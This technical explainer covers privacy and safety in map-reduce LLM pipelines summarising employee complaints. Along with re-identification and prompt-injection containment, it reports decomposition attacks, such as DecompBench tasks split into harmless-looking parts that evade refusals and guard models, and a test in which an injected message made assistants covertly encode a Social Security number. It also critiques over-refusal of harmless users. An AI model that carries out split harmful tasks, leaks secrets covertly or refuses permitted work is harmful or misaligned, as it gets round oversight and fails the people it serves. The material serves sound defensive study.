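The intermediate answers also need protection after the job is done. In the pipeline described earlier, the 28 map answers are 14 times as long as the final summary, so they contain many details that the summary leaves out, in an easily searched form. Deleting them at once would make it hard to trace a mistake. A reasonable rule is to restrict them to people who may already read the complaints, set a date for deletion, and check how long any outside provider keeps its own copies. The pseudonym table is even more sensitive because it links the pseudonyms to the real names. Beskorovainyi's program keeps it in an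 encrypted file on the user's machine, and a company that never needs to restore the names can delete it as soon as the summary has passed its checks.

### Details that identify someone without a name

Removing names does not protect the night-shift worker described earlier, whose traits were common individually but almost unique in combination. Redaction software that reads only one chunk has no basis for deleting "works nights".

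*CAMP* (2026) describes the same weakness in conversations, where a user gives away one harmless detail per message. In four synthetic conversations, tools that masked each message separately left the whole profile exposed. The paper proposes keeping a running record of everything disclosed so far and masking more once the combination becomes risky. Such a small synthetic test is weak evidence of how often this would work, but a pipeline could keep the same kind of record for each complainant across chunks.

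In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, with some details redacted. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that anyone with a language model and web search could recover some of what Anthropic had removed. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, ran this attack on all 1,250 transcripts and found 53 that led to a specific person or a small group. They then anonymised these 53 in several ways and attacked them again with three models.

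| Method | Interviewees identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Presidio, which removes names and other listed categories | 26 to 40 |
| An earlier method in which a model rewrites the text | 10 to 12 |
| AURA, the new method | 0 to 7 |

AURA uses a model with web search to work out which details could identify the person in a transcript. It then masks those passages, generates several replacements, and chooses the version that reveals least. The rewritten transcripts kept between 72% and 76% of the information the researchers marked as useful for analysis.

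All 53 people were identifiable to begin with, so these rates don't apply to ordinary documents. The attackers also relied on public web pages, whereas a complainant's colleagues already know who works nights, which makes them more dangerous readers than a stranger with a search engine. The method of replacing specific details with vaguer ones still applies to the complaints file. For example, a new night worker who takes the company bus can become "a warehouse employee". The software has to see the whole file, or at least all the intermediate answers together, to choose which details to replace.

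### Secrets that affect ordinary answers

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to remove names rather than leave them in and instruct every sub-call never to mention them. The paper tests whether private text in a model's context changes the model's answers to unrelated requests enough for somebody to work out what the text was.

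In the main experiment, a model's instructions contained a random secret number that was one, two, four or eight digits long, and an order never to reveal it. The researchers asked for harmless things, such as a list of numbers of the same length, and trained small models to guess the secret from the answers. For each model and length, they drew 1,000 secrets, collected ten answers per secret and prompt, and kept a tenth of the sample for the final test.

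All eight proprietary models refused to give the secret number when asked directly. The attack used harmless answers to recover every two-digit secret held by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, it recovered 82% of Opus's and 44% of Gemini's. With eight-digit secrets, it recovered at most 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The attack did no better than chance against GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast when secrets had four or more digits.

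Models probably leak the secret because they avoid the number they are protecting. If a model produces hundreds of two-digit numbers and 47 never appears, the secret is probably 47. Across the eight models, those with stronger avoidance leaked more (a rank correlation of 0.95), although most of that correlation reflects the gap between the leaky models and the two resistant ones. More forceful instructions could increase leakage. When the researchers replaced a terse secrecy instruction with a long policy, they recovered 64% of the digits from Opus, up from 5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked under every wording.

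These are best cases for the attacker, who picked the most revealing prompt for each model. Open-ended requests leaked almost nothing. The attacker also has to question the same deployment repeatedly, which a manager who receives one finished summary can't do.

A second experiment is closer to a document pipeline. Fairoze and colleagues tried to tell from Opus's routine writing whether a particular personal fact, such as a health condition, had been in its context. Their trained classifier detected 64% of the facts that were present, but wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent. A judge that looked only for explicit mentions detected 8%, with 2% false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, the classifier detected 14%. The effect is modest, and the test covered one invented user, but it shows that a summary can pass a search for forbidden facts and still carry traces of them. If the developer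 removes a name before the call, the summary can't carry traces of that name.

Leakage was much greater when the attacker could give the model instructions. In a third experiment, a crafted message led a personal assistant to encode a nine-digit Social Security number in an innocent-looking feature of its replies. The researchers recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus also wrote the number openly in 69 trials, where a simple filter would catch it, while Gemini never wrote it openly.

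### Containing hostile text

Any of the 10,000 staff could try something similar in the complaints file by writing a complaint that includes an instruction to the model, such as to ignore all complaints about the night shift. If the model obeys, this is a prompt injection. In one long call, the model would read that instruction along with all the other complaints, and it could affect how the model treats every one.

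*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of map-reduce that assumes some injections will succeed and limits the damage they can do. A separate model call reads each untrusted document, with no access to the other documents or to tools that could do harm. The developer can then protect the reduce step in one of two ways. Ordinary code can combine the results by a method that a few false entries can't distort much, or a model can combine them after code has checked that each result has a safe form, such as a number or a yes or no.

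One example is an assistant that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. In a careless design, one model reads all the files and can also send email, so instructions in a malicious file could make it send other files to the attacker. In a safer design, a separate, isolated model call reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. Code collects the files marked as invoices, and another model writes and sends the email.

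An injection in a malicious file can still cause the file to be marked as an invoice and sent to accounting. The attacker could do the same by submitting a fake invoice, so the injection adds little. The protection fails if the model that sends the email opens the files to describe them, because it would then read the malicious text.

The other case studies leave similar gaps. A malicious résumé can exaggerate its own candidate's experience but can't lower a rival's score. A dishonest product review can credit its product with every good quality, as a reviewer could without any injection. In a file search, a malicious document can end up in a folder where it doesn't belong.

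A free-text summary doesn't have this protection. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper of the same name, Willison (2025) treats everything a model writes after reading hostile text as under the attacker's control. A map answer written in prose could therefore pass the attacker's instruction on to the reduce call. Short text fields may not be safe either. Willison doubts that the 30-character limit that the paper suggests for one kind of field would stop an inventive attacker.

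For the complaints file, the developer can have each map call fill in a form instead of writing prose. The form might require one of 12 departments, one of eight types of complaint and one of five levels of severity, with code rejecting anything else. That allows 480 different answers, or about nine bits of information, while a nine-digit number needs about 30. An injected instruction could still falsify the entry, but it couldn't pass instructions to the reduce call or leak much private text.

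The form protects other complaints only if each call reads a single complaint. A chunk of 8,000 tokens covers 16 pages, and one hostile complaint could falsify the entries for all the others in its chunk. If the average complaint is a page long, giving each its own call increases the map step from 28 calls to 400. Repeating 300 tokens of instructions in each call brings the step's total input to 320,000 tokens, 39% more than before.

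Besides counts by department, managers want to know what happened. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a related design in which a model arranges text it never reads. The model might write "The most serious complaint was DESCRIPTION_12", and ordinary code would then insert the description. The hostile text never reaches a model that can act on it. However, the arranging model can't condense the descriptions or detect that two of them concern the same broken door. Someone also still has to check the assembled report for details that identify people.

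### When a model refuses one chunk

A model may decline to summarise a complaint about an assault even though the company has good reason to ask, and the pipeline often continues anyway. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when Anthropic's safety classifiers stop a request, the software receives a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A refused request in a batch also counts as succeeded, so monitoring that checks only for errors will miss it. The model can also refuse in ordinary text, and some blocked requests do return an error code.

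When a map call is refused, its answer may be blank. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports 305 refusals on one medical exam, 266 of which contained no text. If code joins 28 map answers and one is empty, nothing in the reduce call's input shows that a chunk is missing. A sentence such as "I can't help with this" is little better, because the reduce call will probably ignore it among 27 real summaries. If a classifier stops an answer halfway, the fragment may look like a short but complete summary.

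Suppose the file contains 12 harassment complaints, nine of them in chunk 17 because the personnel department filed them together. If the model refused to process chunk 17, the summary would include only three complaints, and the managers would conclude that harassment is rare. The error is systematic, because the most serious complaints are the most likely to trigger a refusal.

Zhu and colleagues saw losses of this kind when they asked two Llama models to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. On average the models refused 44% of the requests, most often because of the violence described, and up to 65% of some men's accounts went unread. Across 118 runs, the quality scores had almost no correlation with the share of requests refused, and the best runs found all 11 themes that human readers had identified. A model can still find a theme that comes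 up in many passages after losing half of them, but the results may leave out one man's account of it.

Refusal rates on other material vary widely. Kucherenko and colleagues asked four small models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, with and without telling them that the user worked for a national supreme court. Okonkwo and colleagues used exam and research questions, including 1,000 about abstracts of medical papers. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models open medical questions in nine languages.

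| Material | Model | Refused | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors' interviews | Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Criminal judgments in English, no role stated | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | Kucherenko and colleagues |
| The same judgments, court role stated | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | Kucherenko and colleagues |
| The same judgments, with or without the role | Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3 8B | 0.5% or less | Kucherenko and colleagues |
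| Questions about medical abstracts | Claude Fable 5 | 20.0% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| The same questions | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| Open medical questions | GPT-5.4 | 0.06% | *HealMed* |

The choice of model affects refusal rates more than the subject does. *RefusalBench* (2026) found an even wider spread in refusal rates on harmless biology prompts, from 0.4% for DeepSeek R1 to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6. Evidence on real patient records is thin. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, a content filter blocked three of 200 clinical notes sent to GPT-4, which the researchers then excluded from the analysis. None of these studies used workplace complaints or abuse investigation files, so the company would have to measure the rate on a sample of its own worst pages.

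To prevent unnoticed gaps, the software should record a status for every chunk: answered, nothing relevant, refused, failed or cut short. All 28 chunks must have a status before the reduce step runs. Okonkwo and colleagues detected refusals by checking both the stated reason for stopping and a list of typical phrases. Kucherenko and colleagues also used a second model as a judge, and needed separate phrase lists for French and German. Case numbers are another check. If chunk 17 contains 14 case numbers and its map answer mentions five, someone should investigate.

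Anthropic advises retrying a refused request on a different model, because the same one usually refuses again. Rewording helps little. Okonkwo and colleagues reworded 1,115 refused cases in more neutral terms, and Claude Fable 5 answered 104 of them. The company should choose the second model in advance and hold it to the same privacy rules, so that the most sensitive pages don't go automatically to a provider nobody has approved. If that model also refuses, an authorised person should read the chunk. The software should not cut the chunk into smaller and smaller pieces until they all pass, because that would defeat the safety check just as a decomposition attack does.

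The summary should state any gap that remains. Code should add this statement, because a model might leave it out. The statement could read, "This summary covers 27 of 28 parts of the file. The model declined to process pages 231 to 246, which contain 14 complaints. A personnel officer will review them."

### What isolation takes away

A sub-call that reads one complaint, with names replaced by placeholders, and answers in a fixed form exposes little private text and limits what an injected instruction can do. It also has little basis for judging whether something is wrong. A complaint that quotes a threatening message may look like a threat if the explanation is in the previous chunk. Giving the sub-call more context may not help. Zhu and colleagues explained in many of their prompts that they were analysing interviews with survivors, and in Kucherenko and colleagues' tests, a truthful-sounding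 professional role made Llama refuse far more often.

Isolating the sub-calls can also hide a danger. Suppose three complaints in different chunks describe the same supervisor walking an employee to her car after a late shift. One such complaint looks minor, and a sub-call might record it as "conduct, low severity". Someone who read all three could suspect that the supervisor was following women who worked late. The reduce step can reveal this only if the map answers use the same placeholder for the supervisor and keep the details about the car and the late shift. The supervisor could also use those details to work out who complained.

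## Why a check on each sub-call can miss the harm of the whole

A filter that checks the three complaints about the supervisor one at a time may classify each correctly and still miss the pattern. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because no single complaint contains the evidence. The same limit applies to a privacy check on each of forty summaries and to a guard model that screens individual requests from the public.

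### Why no threshold is good enough

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define a filter as a function of a single string of text:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and x′ otherwise

P is the set of permitted strings, and x′ is a permitted replacement such as a refusal. The function takes one input, x, but harm can depend on a set of strings. For example, two strings a and b can do damage together even though each is harmless alone.

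Suppose strings a and b are harmless separately but harmful together. One person asks only for a, another only for b, and a third for both. A filter that permits both strings gives the third person the harmful pair, while a filter that blocks either string withholds something harmless from the person who asked only for that string. Any filter that judges items one at a time therefore makes at least one mistake. Many filters block items whose risk score exceeds a threshold, but moving the threshold only changes which mistake occurs. Better training doesn't help either, because even a filter that judges each item perfectly makes one of these mistakes.

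In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves the same point for software agents. In Spera's notation, the rule ({u₁, u₂}, {f}) means that anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ can also obtain f. If f is forbidden, an agent with only u₁ and an agent with only u₂ both pass a safety check because neither can reach f alone, but together they can. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known the underlying mathematics. Spera also examined 900 records of agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step with more than one prerequisite. This suggests that such steps are common, but the tasks were ordinary, so the figure doesn't indicate how often combinations are dangerous. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on a related checking method.

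*Runaway Reaction* (2026) applies similar reasoning to skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. It proves that if a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is safe too, because the combination can do everything each skill can do alone. But skills that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. With text, even a harmless whole can have parts that fail a check, because a filter that checks each part separately can block part of a harmless document, such as a complaint that quotes a threat.

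Checking every pair can also miss the harm. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) studied updates to an agent's harness, the software around the model. For each group of three updates, the researchers tested the original system, each update alone, each pair, and all three together. In some groups, only the full set of three caused a safety violation.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) analysed 1,520 skills, of which 651 passed an individual check. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs and nearly 46 million groups of three. Software can check the pairs by comparing short lists of abilities with forbidden patterns, such as reading files and sending data over a network. This flags many pairs for closer inspection, because 46% of the skills could read files and 71% could send data, mostly for ordinary reasons. The developer of a map-reduce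 pipeline has an easier job, since the reduce step produces one particular combination, which the developer can check.

None of this shows that harmful combinations are common. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) point out that a model that can output the letters of the alphabet can in principle supply any forbidden text, but only to someone who already knows which letters to ask for and in what order. Splitting a task helps an attacker only if the attacker knows what to ask and how to join the answers, and the answers supply something the attacker lacks.

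### Three details that together point to one person

Suppose another complainant's story runs through three chunks of the file. One summary includes the complainant's department, which employs 1 in 50 staff. Another includes the year they joined, which they share with 1 in 12 staff, and a third includes their town, where 1 in 40 staff live. If the three details are independent, 1 person in 50 × 12 × 40 = 24,000 fits all of them. In a company of 10,000, the expected number of chance matches is 10,000/24,000, or about 0.42.

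| What a reader knows | Expected number of other staff who match |
|---|---|
| Joining year | 833 |
| Town | 250 |
| Department | 200 |
| Joining year and town | 21 |
| Department and joining year | 17 |
| Department and town | 5 |
| All three | 0.42 |

No single detail comes close to identifying the complainant, and even the most revealing pair leaves about five colleagues who also fit. With all three details, the complainant is probably the only match. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give formulas for this situation. If a description fits a fraction p of people and the population is n, the chance that a person who fits it is the only one is:

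(1 − p)^(n − 1)

With p = 1/24,000 and n = 10,000, this is 0.66. A manager who finds two or three matches can still guess, so the chance of naming the right person is higher:

(1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

This comes to 0.82. In the other 18% of cases the manager would blame a colleague who never complained, which is also a harm.

Rocher and colleagues applied their method to a well-known case in which the researcher Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, from his postcode, date of birth and sex. They estimate a 58% chance that he was the only match and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right man. If the records had also stated that he had five children, the chance that she was right would have been 99.8%. A fact that thousands of people share can therefore make an identification almost certain when the reader already has other facts about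 the person.

People are even easier to identify in small groups. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), sex and age in years distinguish 44% of Americans from everyone else in their census block, the smallest area for which the census publishes figures. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the share is over 95%.

Related details can leave more matches than this calculation suggests, as with the night workers and their bus, but they can also leave fewer. If the town is two hours away and nobody else in the department commutes from it, the department and the town are enough to identify the complainant.

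An item-level filter can't make these distinctions. A rule that deletes any detail shared by fewer than 100 staff would keep all three. Raising the limit to 201 would delete the department, but from every summary, including those that reveal nothing else about the complainant. The managers would then have a list of problems without knowing where they occurred.

### When the check lacks context

A filter can miss the harm of a combination for three reasons. It may not see the other parts, the part may be something people also request for harmless purposes, or each part may carry a small risk that is acceptable once but not when repeated. The remedies differ, so a developer should know which problem a pipeline has.

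Missing context is the simplest of these, and it affects models as well as filters. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that Claude could unknowingly contribute to outcomes that its strictest rules are meant to prevent.

Giving the filter more information can help, but the benefit varies. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested language models as judges of requests, with and without information explaining each request. The information consistently improved their judgements on one set of prompts but made no significant difference on another. Irrelevant text did little harm to most of the models' judgements, which suggests that a developer can include some surrounding material without much risk of confusing the filter.

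The filter also needs the right kind of context. To protect the complainant, it needs the staff list as well as the other summaries. For the supervisor, a list of earlier complaints would be more useful. Adding the neighbouring chunk wouldn't help in either case if the relevant details were a hundred pages apart.

### When harmless people ask for the same thing

More context about the request may not help if harmful and harmless users ask for the same thing in the same words. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* calls such requests dual-use and notes that they are especially common in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's example is a question about child predators' tactics, which could come from an abuser or a worried parent.

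Bayes' rule shows what a filter can infer from a single request. In its odds form:

odds of a harmful purpose after the request = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often harmful users make the request than harmless ones do. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 has a harmful purpose, and 20% of those users make a certain request, compared with 2% of everyone else. The ratio is 10, so the odds that a user who makes the request has a harmful purpose are about 1:1,000, up from 1:9,999 for users in general. About 999 of every 1,000 people who make the request have no harmful purpose.

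Among a million users, a filter that blocked this request would refuse about 20,000 harmless people to stop 20 harmful ones. That is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful user does more good than about 1,000 wrongful refusals do harm. This might be true of help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but it probably isn't true of most other harms, particularly if the answer is in any textbook and the refusal stops nobody. Anthropic's constitution lists free availability among the things Claude should weigh, and warns against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

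Some prompts are plainly harmful on their own, but a check on a single prompt can't detect misuse when harmless users and misusers send it in identical words. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the defender's aim as reducing misuse while keeping the service useful for the harmless majority. It also says that misuse is impossible to detect from individual prompts, which is too strong as a general statement.

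Several requests together can be much more informative than one. If the same user makes three requests, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, and the requests are independent within each group of users, the combined ratio is 1,000. This raises the probability of a harmful purpose from 0.01% to about 9%. Ten of every eleven users who make all three requests are still harmless, so a provider would have reason to look more closely but not to assume guilt. The true probability could also be far lower, because students on the same course might have good reason to ask all three questions.

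OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. For a dual-use question, that may mean general guidance without the details needed to act on it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to comply or refuse, and its unsafe answers were less severe. But this training also works on one answer at a time, so several acceptable answers can still add up to something dangerous.

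### When small risks add up

Even a filter that measured the risk of each answer exactly could let too much through. Information theory makes this easy to see in the complaints file. Singling out one of 10,000 people takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits of information. A detail that fits 1 person in N supplies log₂ N bits:

- the department supplies 5.6 bits
- the town supplies 5.3 bits
- the joining year supplies 3.6 bits

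The total is about 14.6 bits, slightly more than enough. A filter with a limit of 6 bits per summary would pass all three.

The developer could lower the limit so that even forty summaries about the same person couldn't reach 13.3 bits. Each summary could then reveal only a third of a bit, so any detail in it would have to fit about 79% of the staff. Almost nothing worth reporting about a complaint fits that many people. Few complaints run through forty chunks, but the developer can't know in advance which ones run through only three, so the limit has to allow for the worst case.

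Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, prove a similar result for answers that help someone reach a forbidden conclusion. They use a measure called impermissible information leakage, which captures how far a set of answers raises someone's confidence in that conclusion. If a safeguard limits the expected leakage of each answer to ε, then the leakage from k separate answers is at most:

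kε + a term for the dependence between the answers

The extra term is zero under certain independence conditions. Otherwise, answers that are revealing only in combination can push the total risk above kε, so adding up the individual risks could underestimate it.

Glukhov and colleagues use a simple safeguard to show how much usefulness a guarantee would sacrifice. It returns the model's real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. Suppose the most revealing possible answer leaks 2 units, and the provider wants to keep the total below 1 unit over 20 independent questions. Each answer can then leak 0.05 units on average, so t is 0.05/2, or 2.5%. A harmless user would get a real answer to one question in forty, and the proof shows that expected usefulness falls in the same proportion.

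Nobody would run a service that way, and a less crude safeguard could do better by restricting only the answers that bear on a forbidden conclusion. But the researchers also prove that, under any safeguard of this type, an answer can be very useful to a harmless person only if that person wants to know something different enough from what an attacker wants to know, or if the answer makes an attacker more confident of something harmless. Much dual-use knowledge meets neither condition.

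Privacy researchers faced this problem earlier, when attackers identified people in data without names. One response, as Glukhov and colleagues recall, was differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results to limit what they reveal about any one person. The company could use it directly for counts in the complaints summary, such as the number of complaints per department. But it is much harder to add noise to a description of what happened without making the description false.

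### How this differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give an answer that its developer has forbidden. If it works, the forbidden answer appears in the output, where a filter can detect it. A decomposition attack splits a task into parts and can succeed without any such answer. According to Glukhov and colleagues (2024), a jailbreaker wants a particular output from the model, while someone who splits a task wants to learn something from the outputs taken together.

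Not every attack spread over several messages is a decomposition attack. Some jailbreaks lead a model gradually from harmless messages to a forbidden one, and others break up a forbidden word so that an input filter won't recognise it. Both still require the model to produce forbidden text at the end, so a filter that reads the final answer could stop them.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* measured what someone can do without bypassing a model's safeguards. One test asked for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused, and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3% of the time, usually failing because it wasn't capable enough. Together, they succeeded 43% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers split the task but gave every part to just one of these models, the rate stayed at about 3% or below, so the gain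 came from combining different models, not from splitting alone. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help.

Brown and colleagues compared jailbreaks with question splitting on 50 multiple-choice biology questions, chosen because safety-trained models tended to refuse them and weaker models got them wrong. They allowed each attack 12 calls per question. GPT-5 answered 1% of the questions correctly when asked directly and at most 19% under four kinds of jailbreak. Splitting the questions raised this to 45%, or 51% after the researchers trained the splitter. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, the best jailbreak reached 89% and the best splitting method 82%. Some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses.

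Better resistance to jailbreaks therefore doesn't bring the same protection against splitting. But checks on single requests still had some effect in this test. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the parts and declined many of the others, presumably because they looked suspicious. A stricter test would use parts that look harmless to nearly every filter.

### DecompBench: the same tasks, whole and in parts

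Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built such a test, called DecompBench, for agents that act through software tools. It contains 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The agents work in a simulated office with a database, a chat system, file storage and a code repository. A valid task has to meet four criteria:

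- The whole task is plainly harmful.
- It requires several steps that depend on one another.
- Each part is harmless when considered alone.
- The whole task is too difficult for a weak model without safety training.

The last criterion matters because an attacker would have no reason to split a task that an unrestricted weak model could complete alone. To check this criterion, the researchers gave every task, unsplit, to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals disabled. The model refused none of the tasks but didn't fully complete any of them.

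The tasks produced 1,522 parts, about six each. To check that the parts looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues showed each one on its own to three guard models. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of them benign, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. On a sample of 150 parts, the models' labels matched one human annotator's 95% to 99% of the time. Blocking every part that a guard model flagged would have interrupted only about a fifth of the tasks, even if each flagged part belonged to a different task.

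Seven agents then attempted every task both as a single prompt and as a series of parts, with the conversation cleared between parts. Changes to the simulated office carried over from one part to the next, so later steps could build on earlier ones. The researchers counted a refusal if the agent declined any part, and a completion only if the final state of the office passed every check for that task.

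| Model | Refused, whole | Refused, in parts | Completed, whole | Completed, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

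Six of the seven models refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when given them in parts. Splitting the tasks raised these models' completion rates from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Splitting made less difference for Qwen3-Coder-30B because it refused far fewer of the whole tasks.

Of the split tasks that an agent didn't complete, between 68% and 97% failed because of a mistake rather than a refusal. For example, the agent sent a malformed command or used a wrong value from an earlier step. Such mistakes offer little protection against harm, because a more capable agent may not make them.

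The newer GPT-5.6 Sol completed 20 percentage points fewer of the split tasks than GPT-5-mini, but only about 11 of those points come from additional refusals. The rest come from additional errors, which the researchers, after reading the agents' records, attribute to overthinking.

Splitting a task also hides its purpose and replaces one long job with several short ones that are easier to carry out. For the models that refused nearly every whole task, the fall in refusals is the clearest sign that hiding the purpose mattered. The rise in completions reflects both effects, and the comparison can't separate them.

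The parts in DecompBench also looked harmless by design. The 97% figure confirms that the design worked, but it can't be used to estimate how often guard models miss the parts of real attacks. The effect was smaller on MT-AgentRisk, an older collection of 365 tasks not designed for this kind of splitting. There, GPT-5-mini's refusals fell from 46% to 24% and its completions rose from 33% to 49%.

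The simulated office may also lack safeguards that real companies have, such as access controls and staff who might notice an altered record. All the tasks are in English, and nearly half concern audit tampering or financial crime. The four largest models had only one run each, and GPT-4o fully or partly judged about a quarter of the checks. The agents started each part with no memory of the others, so the experiment does not show how many of these tasks a monitor would have caught by reading all six parts together.

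## Measures of whether the combined output is more harmful than its parts

A developer who suspects that forty acceptable summaries add up to an unacceptable one needs a way to measure the problem, at least to check whether a fix has worked. Several measures exist, and they can give conflicting results for the same pipeline because they compare different things.

### The aggregation gap

The most direct measure is the aggregation gap, which is the harm score of the aggregate output minus the highest score of any single sub-call's output:

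aggregation gap = h(aggregate output) − highest h(single output)

The function h can be any harm score, such as a grader's rating or the probability that a reader identifies someone. The gap is a working measure, not an agreed standard. In the complaints file, h could be the probability that a manager names the right complainant. Using the department, joining year and town from the earlier calculation, that probability is 0.5% for the most revealing single summary and 82% for all three together, a gap of about 81 percentage points.

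The comparison uses the highest score of any single output because an item-level filter checks each output separately. Such a filter can detect at most the harm in the most harmful single output, so the gap measures the additional harm it cannot detect.

The output can be harmful even when the gap is small. If an intermediate summary names the complainant and the final summary repeats the name, both get the maximum score and the gap is zero. If the reduce step removes the name, the gap is negative, but the intermediate summary still contains the name. A developer should therefore report both scores alongside the gap.

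Subtraction also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, which is rarely true of a rubric. Suppose graders score outputs from 0 to 4. At level 2 a reader could narrow the complainant down to about 20 people, at level 3 to about four, and at level 4 to one. In pipeline A, the worst single summary scores 0 and the final summary scores 2. In pipeline B, the scores are 3 and 4. Pipeline A has the larger gap, but the chance of correctly guessing the complainant rises only from almost nothing to 5%, while in pipeline B it rises from 25% to 100%. A probability is a better measure where the developer can estimate one. Otherwise, the developer can count the test cases in which each individual output is within the acceptable limit but the aggregate output exceeds it, since that count depends only on the order of the levels.

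Random grading errors make the gap look smaller, because the highest of many scores is often too high. If 28 map answers are equally harmless and the grader's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score will be about one point too high on average. Grading each answer several times and averaging the results reduces the problem.

The gap can also be large when the parts contributed almost nothing. Suppose a newspaper reported that a driver had complained about the loading-bay door, and the reduce model was trained on the article. The model might add the driver's name to the final summary from its training data. If the worst single summary scores 0.05 and the final summary 0.90, the gap is 0.85, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the map answers revealed too much. The final summary is still harmful, but stricter map prompts wouldn't prevent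 that.

To find the cause, the developer can run the reduce model with no summaries, then with each summary alone, and then with all of them. If the model scores 0.80 with no summaries, the summaries account for at most 0.10 of the final score. If it scores 0.05 with no summaries and 0.85 with one particular summary, that summary is enough to prompt the model to recall the article, and combining it with the others adds little. Only a large increase from the highest single-summary score to the full-set score shows that the combination is responsible.

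### Misuse uplift

Misuse uplift is how much more often a harmful task succeeds with a strong model's help than without it. Brown and colleagues write it as:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

T is a set of harmful tasks. The first rate is the share of them that someone completes using a strong model with safeguards, through a direct request, a jailbreak or a decomposition attack. The second rate is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes when asked directly. In the earlier test of writing code with a security flaw, Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with help from Claude 3 Opus, an uplift of 26 percentage points.

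Uplift and the aggregation gap can differ greatly on the same task. If a jailbreak makes a strong model give a complete forbidden answer in one reply, the uplift may be large, but there is no gap because one output contains all the harm. Six harmless answers might instead combine into something dangerous that a weak model could have written alone, in which case the gap is large but the uplift is zero.

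The measured uplift depends heavily on what people can do without the strong model. If a weak model already completes 90% of the tasks, the uplift can't exceed 10 percentage points. For this reason, Brown and colleagues kept only questions that weak models usually get wrong in their BSD benchmark. They found that internet searches and unrestricted open-weight models could solve most tasks in existing safety tests, so a fair comparison should allow the person without the strong model to use both.

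Uplift can also fall when the strong model hasn't changed, because the success rate without it rises as freely available models improve. The combined output is as dangerous as before, but refusing to help with it prevents less harm.

The definition doesn't separate the strong model's knowledge from any benefit of splitting the task. To separate the two, Brown and colleagues used harmless questions that the strong model would answer directly. Splitting those questions gave worse results than asking them whole. This suggests that the gains on harmful questions came from the strong model's answers, and that splitting helped only by avoiding refusals.

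The same calculation works for privacy. If supervisors could identify 30% of complainants from shift rotas and gossip, and 45% after also reading the summary, the summary's uplift is 15 percentage points. This figure measures how much the summary adds to an existing risk, but the company can't tell from it whether the added risk comes from one careless sentence or from several details combined. It is also a rate over many cases, so the company can't use it to decide whether a particular summary is safe to release.

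### Impermissible information leakage

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues calculate this measure from how strongly someone believes a forbidden conclusion before and after reading a set of replies. Suppose a supervisor knows that one of four people complained and considers each equally likely. The probability the supervisor assigns to the true complainant starts at 0.25. It might rise to 0.30 after the supervisor reads one summary, and to 0.70 after they read all of them.

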